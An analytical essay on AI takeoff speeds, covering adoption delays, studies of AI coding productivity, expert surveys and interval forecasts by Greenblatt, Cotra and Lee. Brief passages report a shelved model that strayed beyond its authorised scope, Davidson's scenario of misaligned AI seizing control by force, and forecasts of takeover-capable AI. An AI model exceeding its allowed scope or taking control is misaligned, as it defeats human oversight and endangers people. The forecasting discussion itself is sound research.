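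Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, customers on GPT-6 Astra could move two versions ahead in one step. When a company shelves a model in the middle of a series, the next release looks like a bigger jump to customers than to the company's researchers.

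#### What a delay does to the feedback loop

Holding a model back from customers hides the level a company's AI has reached, but does little to slow its research as long as its own staff can use the model. The main cost is lost revenue, which pays for chips. A company that sold nothing for a year would have trouble buying the compute for its next model.

Keeping a model from the staff slows the loop directly. If a model makes overall progress s times as fast and the staff work without AI for D months, they reach the next level D(1 − 1/s) months later than they would have with the model. With Greenblatt's estimates of the overall speed-up, six months without a 3x AI delays the company by a little over two months, and six months without a 10x AI delays it by about four. If the staff can use a 3x AI during the six months without the 10x AI, the delay is three months.

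Restrictions on internal use therefore cause longer delays at higher levels, where the levels would otherwise follow each other most closely. A pause in training, by contrast, can delay the next model by the full length of the pause, but researchers can still use existing models for other work. OpenAI's September announcement covered both training and tool use, so the measures would have slowed research in both ways while they lasted.

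### From release to productive use inside a firm

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company with several hundred engineers as it adopted AI. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the product. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

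Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09, so the company needed ten months to reach its goal. AI probably caused only part of this rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate of the gain from AI is 1.46x. Two other methods gave average gains of 1.14x to 1.18x. They consider these estimates too low because the methods attribute much of the company-wide rise in early 2026 to the calendar month rather than to AI.

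Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and the rest of the gain came with continued use. In a month-by-month comparison, the gain was 1.51x after three months, 1.55x after six and 1.99x after nine. Greenblatt uses six months as an example of the time needed to fit AI into people's work, but almost half of the nine-month gain at this company came after that point.

Some of the later gain may have come from better models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, while output was climbing, and He and colleagues could not separate the effect of new models from the effect of practice. When they entered a fake release date in August 2025, a month without any new model, their method found an effect as large as for the real dates. The study therefore doesn't show how long a firm takes to adopt a particular model, and by the time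 developers had learned to use one well, they could already switch to its successor.

This company was an unusually easy case, and He and colleagues call their result an upper bound. Even there, AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. A firm that runs on old software may take much longer to benefit, just as factory owners with old buildings gained little from electric motors at first. Monthly spending on Claude Code also rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold.

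More code also meant more work for reviewers. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The company coped mainly by having AI do the reviewing. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Reviewers left written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. Developers did not undo their changes more often than before, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but this measure would miss code that works now but is hard to maintain later.

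#### Where the gain gets lost

A merged pull request is not yet a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked work beyond that stage, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work on their own.

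| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases (published versions of the software) | 1.3x |

The largest drop comes at the start, between lines of code and files changed. Much of the gain lost there was probably never real, because AI easily writes more lines than a job needs. The drop from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases matters more. Before a release, people have to review the changes, decide what belongs in the new version and prepare the launch, and AI sped up these steps much less. The two studies roughly agree up to pull requests, the last stage He and colleagues measure.

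*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from the software vendor Faros AI that show a similar loss. Among Faros AI's customers, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks, and their review time was 91% higher. The figures compare different teams, and the ones that use AI most may differ in other ways too.

Counting releases may understate the benefit, because each release can contain more than it used to. But Demirer and colleagues looked at how much people used new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. Developers had published more new apps since mid-2025, yet total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or users need time to find the good ones, and the researchers can't tell which from the data. The study also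 mostly leaves out software that companies write for internal use.

Demirer and colleagues explain the losses with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a very poor substitute for the human effort that has to follow it. With this elasticity and equal weights, the formula used earlier for labour and compute gives a rise of only 26% in a stage's output, even with unlimited output from the stage before it, without more human effort.

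If the estimate also holds inside AI companies, 3x AI would be harder to reach. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding, and coding substitutes for the rest of the work with an elasticity of 0.25. By Kwa's formula, even infinitely fast coding would make the researcher only 2.5 times as productive, so a company could not get a 3x AI from better coding tools alone. However, that elasticity is lower than Kwa thinks plausible, and research differs from the projects in this study. An AI company can use an improvement in its next training run without preparing it for customers, which avoids some of the steps where the GitHub developers lost their gains.

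### From some firms to most firms

Statistics on how many firms use AI vary widely, mainly because they count different things. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any of their functions during the past two weeks. A firm can answer yes if one employee asked a chatbot to write an email. The share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. The Bureau used to ask only about AI in producing goods or services, which gave lower figures, so comparing answers from before and after the change would exaggerate the growth.

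If the share grows by another four points every eight months, it will reach 50% in a little under five years. If it follows an S-shaped curve through the two survey results, it will reach 50% in a little over three years and 90% in about nine. Lifland's median for the time from an automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI is 1.25 years. Two survey results are a weak basis for extrapolation, but growth would have to speed up a lot for most firms to adopt one level before the next arrives.

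McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, also from August, has a stricter definition of use. It counts firms that are "scaling" AI agents, which means extending them beyond trials in at least one part of the business. Among firms with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% were doing so, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms that reported any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. One would expect this if firms lose most of the gain from agents in later steps, as the developers on GitHub did.

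Software developers are far ahead of everyone else in using AI. In a 2026 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, cited by He and colleagues, over 70% of developers reported using AI every day. This figure counts people rather than firms, and daily use is a much stricter measure than any use in two weeks.

Revenue, which measures only paid use, gives the most dramatic picture. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8x in 2026. Total revenue growth can accelerate even if no company is growing faster than before. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it increases. For example, if Anthropic starts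 with a fifth of the revenue and grows tenfold every year while the rest grows 3.5-fold, total revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second.

AI companies' revenue can also rise sharply without AI reaching new firms. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code per developer grew twentyfold in nine months. A few heavy users like this can add more revenue than thousands of firms just starting to try a chatbot. The revenue figures are therefore compatible with the slow growth in the Census survey, and they are a better measure of how heavily some firms use AI than of how many firms use it.

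### How delays change the order

Businesses "feel" a level when they make widespread productive use of AI at that level. If the delay is the same for every level, businesses feel the levels in the same order as AI companies reach them, and with the same time between them. The order can change only if a stronger AI spreads faster than a weaker one did. In the example below, a company builds a 3x AI in year 0 and top-expert-dominating AI in year 2.

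| Delay for 3x AI | Delay for top-expert-dominating AI | Businesses feel 3x AI | Businesses feel top-expert-dominating AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 years | Year 5 | Year 7 | Same order, same gap |
| 5 years | 3 years | Year 5 | Year 5 | Both at once |
| 5 years | 1 year | Year 5 | Year 3 | Order reversed |
| 2 years | 5 years | Year 2 | Year 7 | Same order, wider gap |

The order reverses if the delay shrinks by more than the time between the two levels, so levels that are close together are the easiest to reverse. If top-expert-dominating AI follows the automated coder by fifteen months, as in Lifland's median case, the delay has to shrink by more than fifteen months. If it follows by ten years, as it might in one of the stalled takeoffs, the order can reverse only if the weaker system takes more than ten years to spread.

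In practice, businesses that adopted top-expert-dominating AI in year 3 would be unlikely to go back to the weaker 3x AI in year 5. They would skip the 3x AI or abandon it partway through adoption. The reversal would look like a sudden jump from AI that had changed little in most workplaces to AI that could do nearly all the remote work in them. A government that waited to see the effects of the weaker AI before preparing for the stronger one would start too late.

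The example treats all businesses alike, so the jump looks more uniform than it would be. Some firms adopt a new tool in weeks, and many of them would already be using the 3x AI by year 3. Programmers could feel the effects of every level in order, while schools and hospitals felt only those of the last. Inside the AI company, a reversal is very unlikely. Even if its staff need nine months to benefit from a new model, shrinking that delay to zero can't reverse the order of levels that are two years apart.

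### Whether stronger AI will spread faster

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gives several reasons why delays might shrink. A company that can automate its own research may prefer to improve its AI instead of selling it. Once further improvements become hard to find, the company would have a strong incentive to sell, and the economy could then receive superhuman AI very suddenly. Such AI could also help remove the obstacles to its own use, for example by persuading regulators, honestly and with good evidence, to let it work on cures for diseases.

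Davidson's point that it is hard to automate only part of a job also gives a reason why weaker AI could take longer to adopt than stronger AI. Most work is arranged for one person who knows the whole context, so a firm that wants AI to do a fifth of it has to reorganise, which typically takes decades. AI that can do the entire job requires less reorganisation.

Despite these arguments, Davidson weakly expects the opposite if AI is aligned, meaning it does what people want. He thinks it will take about ten years to go from AI actually doing 20% of economic tasks to AI doing more than 95%, compared with about three years to go from AI being able to do 20% to being able to do more than 95%. In the example, the last tasks would have a delay about seven years longer than the first. His reasons are that new technologies usually take decades to show up in economic growth, that workers and organisations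 threatened with replacement will resist, and that people will be reluctant to hand over important decisions, such as those involved in running the government, even to AI they have good reason to trust.

These obstacles are strongest for the last tasks to be handed to AI, so they would stretch out its impact rather than just postpone it. A firm can let AI write its advertisements without settling who is responsible if AI makes a fatal mistake. But society has to settle such questions before it can hand over nearly everything, and greater intelligence alone doesn't settle them.

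Davidson's conclusion changes if AI is misaligned and takes control by force, because regulation and caution then no longer matter and the impact arrives faster than the abilities did. He estimates a 15% chance, which he calls especially uncertain, that when AI first becomes able to disempower humanity, it will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy, not counting its work on AI research. In such an economy, AI would have automated only about 6% of cognitive tasks. He expects AI to be capable of more than 60% of them, and probably more than 85%, before it becomes that dangerous, so this would be an extreme case of a late level arriving before the world has felt the effects of the early ones.

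Both of his scenarios are mostly about the wider economy. Within AI research, where the obstacles are weaker, he expects AI's impact to follow its abilities closely.

In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), Daniel Paleka gives a different reason to expect a sudden impact. He argues that the leading AI companies' real goal is to automate their own research, and that they work on other jobs only as far as they need to raise or earn money. They constantly push AI to its limits in research, so its abilities there improve fairly steadily. In other fields, easy gains go unused because the companies haven't made them a priority. Once AI research is automated, the companies can turn to other jobs and automate many of them quickly. A teacher or novelist would then experience a more abrupt change than an AI researcher. Paleka expects that for a year or two, the models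 on sale will perform far below their potential on anything unrelated to AI research.

An AI company can also adapt AI to its own work more easily than other firms can. It knows which tasks slow its researchers down, can record how they do them, and can train the next model on those records. A school usually has to use the model as it is. This helps explain how AI could greatly speed up research at Anthropic while most American businesses reported not using AI.

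Davidson attributes the wait to people being slow to use AI that can already do the work, while Paleka thinks AI can't yet do the work well because nobody has trained it to. If Paleka is right, a teacher sees no gradual change even in a school that adopts every new model on the day of its release. But training AI to teach well would remove only this cause of delay. The school might still take years to change its lessons and rules, so a quick rise in AI's abilities outside research doesn't guarantee a quick impact.

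The growth in revenue also counts against Paleka's account, at least in its strongest form. The more customers will pay for help with law or accounting, the more reason the companies have to train for it now, especially since that money buys the chips for their research. Davidson notes that if the leading companies neglect the wider economy, others may specialise in it. Programmers use AI much more than other people do, which fits Paleka's argument, but this would also be true if coding were simply easier for AI to learn from examples and tests.

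There is little evidence so far that stronger tools get past the human bottlenecks more easily. Demirer and colleagues estimated the effects of different generations of tools separately. Autocomplete made developers write 3.3 times as many lines of code and raised releases by 10%. Agents that work alongside developers increased lines of code 8.4 times, but raised releases by only 20%. The newer tools did more of the early work, but most of the extra output still didn't get through the later stages to release.

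This could change if AI takes over the later stages too. In an article by MIT Sloan, Demirer advises firms to find where people spend too much time and use AI there. The company that He and colleagues studied did this with code review, and some firms have gone further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instruction to its agents that humans must not review code. Other developers insist that a person must remain accountable for every change.

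If more firms follow StrongDM, a reversal could happen first in software, because a firm can drop its own review rules whenever it trusts the AI enough. Hospitals must follow rules imposed by regulators and insurers, so their delay would shrink only as fast as those institutions changed, however capable the AI.

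## Surveys and expert forecasts: how far apart people place the levels

Several groups have asked AI researchers and forecasters when they expect AI to reach different levels. News reports usually give the date for a single level, but the interval between two levels is more informative about takeoff. People who disagree by decades about when AI will match humans may still agree on how quickly the next level will follow.

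Published estimates of the time between the levels range from about a year to more than half a century. Part of that range comes from how the questions are worded, and much of the rest comes from whether the machines must also do physical work.

### Every task and every occupation

Since 2016, AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. One question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was about "full automation of labor", meaning that for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions include physical work and leave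 out only work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, so they describe something close to full human obsolescence.

The two milestones should therefore arrive at about the same time, yet respondents have put them decades apart in every survey. The table lists the year by which the combined forecast for each milestone reaches a 50% chance. The figures for December 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the edition that AI Impacts published in September 2026.

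| Answers from | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

This difference is probably not just an adoption delay, because AI Impacts told respondents in both questions to "think feasibility, not adoption". Anyone who followed the instruction ignored the years that firms need to buy machines and reorganise. Some respondents probably forgot it, since it's hard to imagine a fully automated occupation without imagining workplaces where this has happened. But for adoption to explain the whole difference, respondents would have had to forget the instruction only when answering about occupations.

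Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know what causes it. They note that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents also had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation they thought would be among the last. Thinking about the hardest case may well have led them to give a later date than people who read "every task" and pictured typical ones. And because 1,714 people answered about tasks and only 774 about occupations, many never had to reconcile the two answers.

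The difference also grows with the probability. In 2023, the dates for a 10% chance were 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations, ten years apart, while the dates for a 50% chance were 69 years apart. A sizeable group seems to expect a few occupations to remain unautomated for a very long time. If people instead believed that automating a whole job takes a fixed time longer than automating its tasks, the two differences would be similar.

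Even the format of the question changes the forecast. Half of the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the others gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. Respondents put a 50% chance of machines that can do every task 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second.

AI Impacts also asked directly how likely it is that, once high-level machine intelligence exists, AI will be vastly better than humans in all professions within two years and within thirty years. The median answers were 10% and 60%, so the typical respondent expected this step to take more than two years but less than thirty. That is a harder milestone than full automation of labour, yet subtracting the dates puts full automation 69 years after high-level machine intelligence. Long tails explain part of the discrepancy, as they did for Lifland's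 median dates, but it would still be odd for the harder milestone to come sooner, so the direct question is probably the better guide.

Respondents were about equally divided on the feedback loop argument, which holds that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave the argument an even chance of being right.

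*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) treats the two questions as measurements of the same event and combines them, which gives a 20% chance that it happens by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Combining them makes sense if the gap between the answers comes from the wording, but it hides a real difference if respondents meant that the last few occupations will take much longer.

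The newest edition is also limited by its date, because its answers are from December 2024, before almost all the evidence of acceleration at AI companies. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers, about 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts gets its addresses.

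This probably lengthens the intervals. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff of leading AI companies. But a sample with more company staff would not necessarily be more accurate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may already include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. People who expect explosive progress also have more reason to join the companies that pursue it.

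### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry and policy experts, and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events of all kinds. In spring 2026, it asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, defined as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

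This milestone is easier than high-level machine intelligence because it leaves out physical jobs, but the panel's date for it is eight years later than the date for the harder milestone in AI Impacts' newest survey. Taken literally, the two dates would mean that machines can do all work before they can do office work. Taking one date from each survey therefore doesn't show how far apart the levels are.

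The panel's forecasts for 2030 cover both capability and adoption. The Forecasting Research Institute described a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer, finishes years of research in days or weeks and writes prize-worthy novels. Its *Introducing LEAP* now reports that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that this scenario best matches the state of AI. The institute first presented the figure as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen, and corrected it after criticism from a writer called titotal. An expert who is certain that about a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 23% even if they think the scenario will probably not happen.

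The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. Members of the public expected 10%, according to Portfolio. The experts took seriously the possibility that AI would outperform every software engineer in 2030, but they also expected people to do more than four-fifths of their work without any AI. This doesn't necessarily mean they expect long adoption delays, because a median forecast mostly reflects the futures that people find most likely, in which AI is weaker. To learn what delay the panel expects, the institute would have to ask how many hours AI will assist with if the rapid scenario comes true.

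In another study, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasters considered the speed of progress rather than a level. They estimated the probability that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That is three times the earlier pace, slightly less than Greenblatt expects from a 10x AI. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. The estimate rose to 18%, apparently among the superforecasters, for scenarios in which AI beats human researchers at month-long projects. They thought a threefold pace unlikely even with such AI, which suggests they expect compute or other bottlenecks to limit much of the benefit.

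The most recent survey, which the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026, questioned only 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% of them thought AGI already existed. Some 26% thought AI could already improve itself with little human help, but only 6% thought superintelligence existed. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that 52% believed AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough and about 70% believed superintelligence would. People who expect superintelligence to need a breakthrough have a reason to expect a long gap before it, because breakthroughs can't be scheduled. However, the respondents clearly have different systems in mind, since about a fifth of them think AGI already exists.

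### Greenblatt's forecasts and the first check on them

Greenblatt has forecast the intervals between levels that he defined fairly carefully. In early 2025, his median date for 10x AI was January 2030, with a one-in-four chance that it would arrive by January 2027. He expected AI that could automate virtually all remote work to arrive a median of 1.5 years after 10x AI. AI capable enough to make an immediate takeover very plausible, if nobody took countermeasures, would arrive a median of two years after 10x AI. He later publicly moved his median for 10x AI to January 2031.

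He expected the levels to be close together because the acceleration would spread from software research to hardware research and chip production. A commenter who works on business uses of AI agreed about the acceleration but predicted "a year or ten" between AI that could do most remote work and AI that did it. The commenter thought managers adopt a machine only once it is so much better than people that the managers have no reason left to wait.

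Greenblatt's intervals describe capability, not adoption, so he and the commenter could both be right. If they are, AI that could take over would exist about six months before AI did most office work, even if adoption took only a year, the commenter's lower figure.

Another reader asked what the government and the public would notice in the meantime. Greenblatt guessed that, if the levels came early, well-informed people like himself would know roughly what was happening within six months, but that it would not stand out to the wider world. He thought even a six-month delay could be fatal. Someone pointed out in reply that how much outsiders notice would also depend on how the company used the AI. A secret is harder to keep if the whole staff works with the system than if five vetted people do.

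In a late 2025 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated a 6% chance that the "powerful AI" Anthropic had predicted for late 2026 or early 2027 would exist by early 2027. This AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and, as he interpreted it, could fully automate AI research. He expected much weaker AI by then, which would make research engineers about twice as fast and usually succeed at tasks that took them a full working day.

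He also calculated that, for Anthropic to be right, engineers would have to be 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, almost three times as fast in June and about five times as fast in September. In August, Kokotajlo estimated the coding uplift at 2, well below this path but already at the level that Greenblatt had expected for early 2027.

In the spring of 2026, Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. He had expected AI to handle easily checked software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests, but now thought it could handle tasks around twenty times as long.

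According to Zvi, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. In Greenblatt's own formula, with a 25% loss for scarce compute, that corresponds to a labour acceleration between 1.5 and 2. METR's central estimates for Anthropic imply a larger speed-up from AI alone, by a factor of 1.72, which corresponds to a labour acceleration of about 3.4.

If these estimates are right, the gain from AI was two to five times what Greenblatt had expected. He may have been closer than that, since METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3, the top of his range. But he wrote in April that he would "radically shorten" his timelines if Anthropic's staff really were four times as productive, and 3.4 is not far below that.

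The effect on the intervals depends on why he was wrong. If Anthropic simply built a strong system earlier than he expected, all his dates should move earlier, but the intervals can stay the same. If AI of a given strength speeds up research more than he assumed, the later levels should also be closer together.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Ajeya Cotra proposed a different set of levels in a 2026 essay for Planned Obsolescence, based on a thought experiment in which everyone working in a sector disappears. If that happened today, output in every major sector would fall to zero. Tractors, for example, make farmers much more productive, but they would stand still without farmers.

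Machines reach "adequacy" in a sector when they can produce something without people, however slowly and badly. They reach "parity" when removing the machines would slow the sector more than removing the people would. They reach "supremacy", the point at which human work in the sector is obsolete, when removing the people would increase output. This is already the case in chess if the goal is to win as many games as possible per dollar.

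Under this scheme, a high labour acceleration does not determine which level AI has reached. Suppose AI makes a company's research staff ten times as productive. If the AI got stuck whenever nobody guided it, the company would have a 10x AI that had not even reached adequacy. The AI would reach parity once it could do as much research alone as the unaided staff. Dismissing the staff at that point would still cut the company's research labour by 90%, so parity can come well before obsolescence. The AI Futures Project describes its automated coder as a system so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work, which makes it a parity milestone for coding.

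Cotra applies the three levels to AI research and to AI production, meaning the chips, factories, machines and power plants that AI needs. She expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years and wouldn't be shocked if it had already happened. It would be hard to notice, since no company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it. She expects parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. In Greenblatt's comparison at Redwood Research, Cotra's median for parity is early 2030 in AI research and mid-2032 in AI production.

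She puts only about two and a half years between the two fields because she expects AI research to supply what production lacks. At parity in AI research, companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. Their work would lead to AI that needs far less data than today's systems to learn new skills, including operating robots, running mines and making chips. The companies would then mainly have to build enough robots and put the AI to work in enough places.

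In January 2026, Cotra also doubted that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. AI and chip companies sell few consumer products that need regulatory approval, they like new technology, and an AI company can take over a slow supplier's work. By the time AI can do everything, these companies will already have automated much of their work with earlier systems, so a new one should fit in easily.

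Greenblatt, using slightly different definitions, expects parity in AI research in early 2031 and parity in both AI production and everything needed to win wars in late 2034. His median date for top-expert-dominating AI is also in 2034, about three and a half years after his median date for parity in AI research, although his median estimate of the time between those two milestones is about 1.75 years. So he expects AI to dominate cognitive work at about the time it becomes more valuable than people in mines and factories.

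This doesn't mean he expects cognitive and full obsolescence at the same time. At parity, people could still be useful in many physical jobs. If a power plant runs at a tenth of its normal output without people, they are not obsolete there. Cotra's supremacy in AI production is much closer to full obsolescence. She thinks it requires such a wide range of physical skills that people would then be worse than useless in practically any contest with a measurable physical outcome.

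### Lee's objections

Cotra's most demanding early milestone is self-sufficient AI, a population of AI systems that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Such a population would need robots to repair its power plants, mine its raw materials and manufacture its chips, so the milestone corresponds roughly to adequacy in AI production. In January 2026, Cotra thought it might be reached within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she debated this forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. Lee put the chance within twenty years below 10%. His median was fifty years, and he gave a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen.

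Cotra and Lee disagree less about AI's cognitive abilities than these numbers suggest. According to Cotra, Lee had written that he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary intelligence within ten years. He also thought that AI could in principle run a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace those people. Lee therefore probably places cognitive and full obsolescence decades apart, while Cotra places them only a few years apart.

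Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world take longer than people expect. He reported on a company whose delivery robots, essentially boxes on wheels, seemed ready to spread everywhere. Six years later, the company had grown a lot, but its robots were still far from common, even though they needed no major breakthrough. Humanoid robots are much harder to build. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a human body works for decades, while a prototype may need repairs after a few days. Lee expects that producing hundreds of millions of cheap, durable robots will take another ten to twenty years after someone has a good prototype.

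Cotra replied that today's humanoid robots may be limited more by their "brains" than by their bodies. If so, better AI would make existing designs useful, and manufacturers could expand production along a predictable curve, as they did with solar panels. She put current output at about 10,000 a year. If that doubled every year and no robots wore out, there would be about 5 million after eight years and 80 million after twelve. So her ten-year forecast is plausible on this route if a few million robots are enough, as she suggests, but not if AI needs hundreds of millions.

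It's unclear whether production can keep doubling. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* notes that humanoid production has grown faster than production of many other products did at a similar stage, but it started from tiny numbers. Most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work. Lee adds that a robot that has to go back to the factory every week won't pay for itself, and that nobody can predict when repair costs will fall far enough.

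Lee also expects firms to prefer cheaper, specialised machines that do 95% to 99% of a job and leave the rest to a person. If a mine in Chile needs someone for the last 1%, that person has to be in Chile. Lee thinks that all the mines, forests and telephone poles of a modern economy would together need far more people than the thousands Cotra had suggested, perhaps tens of millions. As in Amdahl's law, the physical work left to people would limit the gains from automating the rest.

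Lee's last objection concerns tacit knowledge, which is what experienced workers know but nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. AI that had never learned what those workers know would be in the same position. Cotra answered that AI companies will have trained their systems on much of this work beforehand, because chip factories already can't meet the demand for AI chips and automation would help to build more of them. She also expected AI to get better at working things out from textbooks and by trial and error. Lee wasn't sure that automation would speed up the factories much, since machines already do most of the routine work and people handle the problems that are hard to describe.

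Cotra's answer about profit is convincing for chip factories but weaker for the thousands of minor suppliers they depend on, where nobody gains much by automating the last few jobs. She expects general-purpose robots to do those jobs, so her forecast depends on the technology Lee doubts most. She also considers a second route, in which superintelligent AI skips robots and designs tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves. Lee thinks this might take decades of research. Robot statistics can't settle that part of the dispute, because it is about how fast a superintelligence could do science.

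Lee and Cotra largely agree about what to watch on the route through robots. Both would look at how many robots manufacturers produce and how quickly those robots improve. Lee would take a rapid rise in cheap, reliable humanoids as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were poor. Cotra wants someone to track how many people the AI supply chain needs over time. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today.

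### Shared assumptions and the record so far

| Forecast | From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task | Vastly better in all professions | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
| Greenblatt, early 2025 | 10x AI | Able to automate virtually all remote work | 1.5 years |
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | Parity in AI research | Top-expert-dominating AI | 1.75 years |
| Cotra, 2026 | Parity in AI research | Supremacy in AI research | Under 1 year |
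| Cotra, 2026 | Parity in AI research | Parity in AI production | 2.5 years (difference between medians) |
| Lee | AI able to direct people in all work | Robots able to replace those people | A decade or more |

The short intervals come mostly from people who know each other's work well. When Greenblatt published his forecast in early 2025, he said that colleagues at Redwood Research and METR held similar views, and another forecaster in the same discussion said he now deferred a lot to engineers at those two organisations. Greenblatt built the timetable in his essay about Anthropic's prediction by compressing the one in *AI 2027*, and Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland all commented on the essay. These forecasters also rely on METR's time horizons. Their agreement that the later levels are one to three years apart is therefore not much stronger evidence than a single careful estimate.

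The researchers in AI Impacts' surveys are more independent of each other, but most have probably spent minutes rather than months on the question. Grace and colleagues caution that expertise in AI research is not expertise in forecasting. Respondents' answers have also changed a great deal between surveys. Between 2016 and 2024, the date for machines that can do every task moved 19 years closer, almost entirely after 2022. But respondents gave later dates in 2023 than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both years.

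Individuals' forecasts have also been wrong in both directions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to write 90% of code by September 2025, but Greenblatt judged that it had not. Greenblatt extrapolated METR's trend to a time horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026, but an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached that by May.

All of these checks concern dates or speeds. Nobody can yet check a forecast of the interval between two levels, because AI has at most just reached the lowest one. If Anthropic had a 3x AI in October 2026, the arrival of the first 10x AI will provide the first measurable interval.
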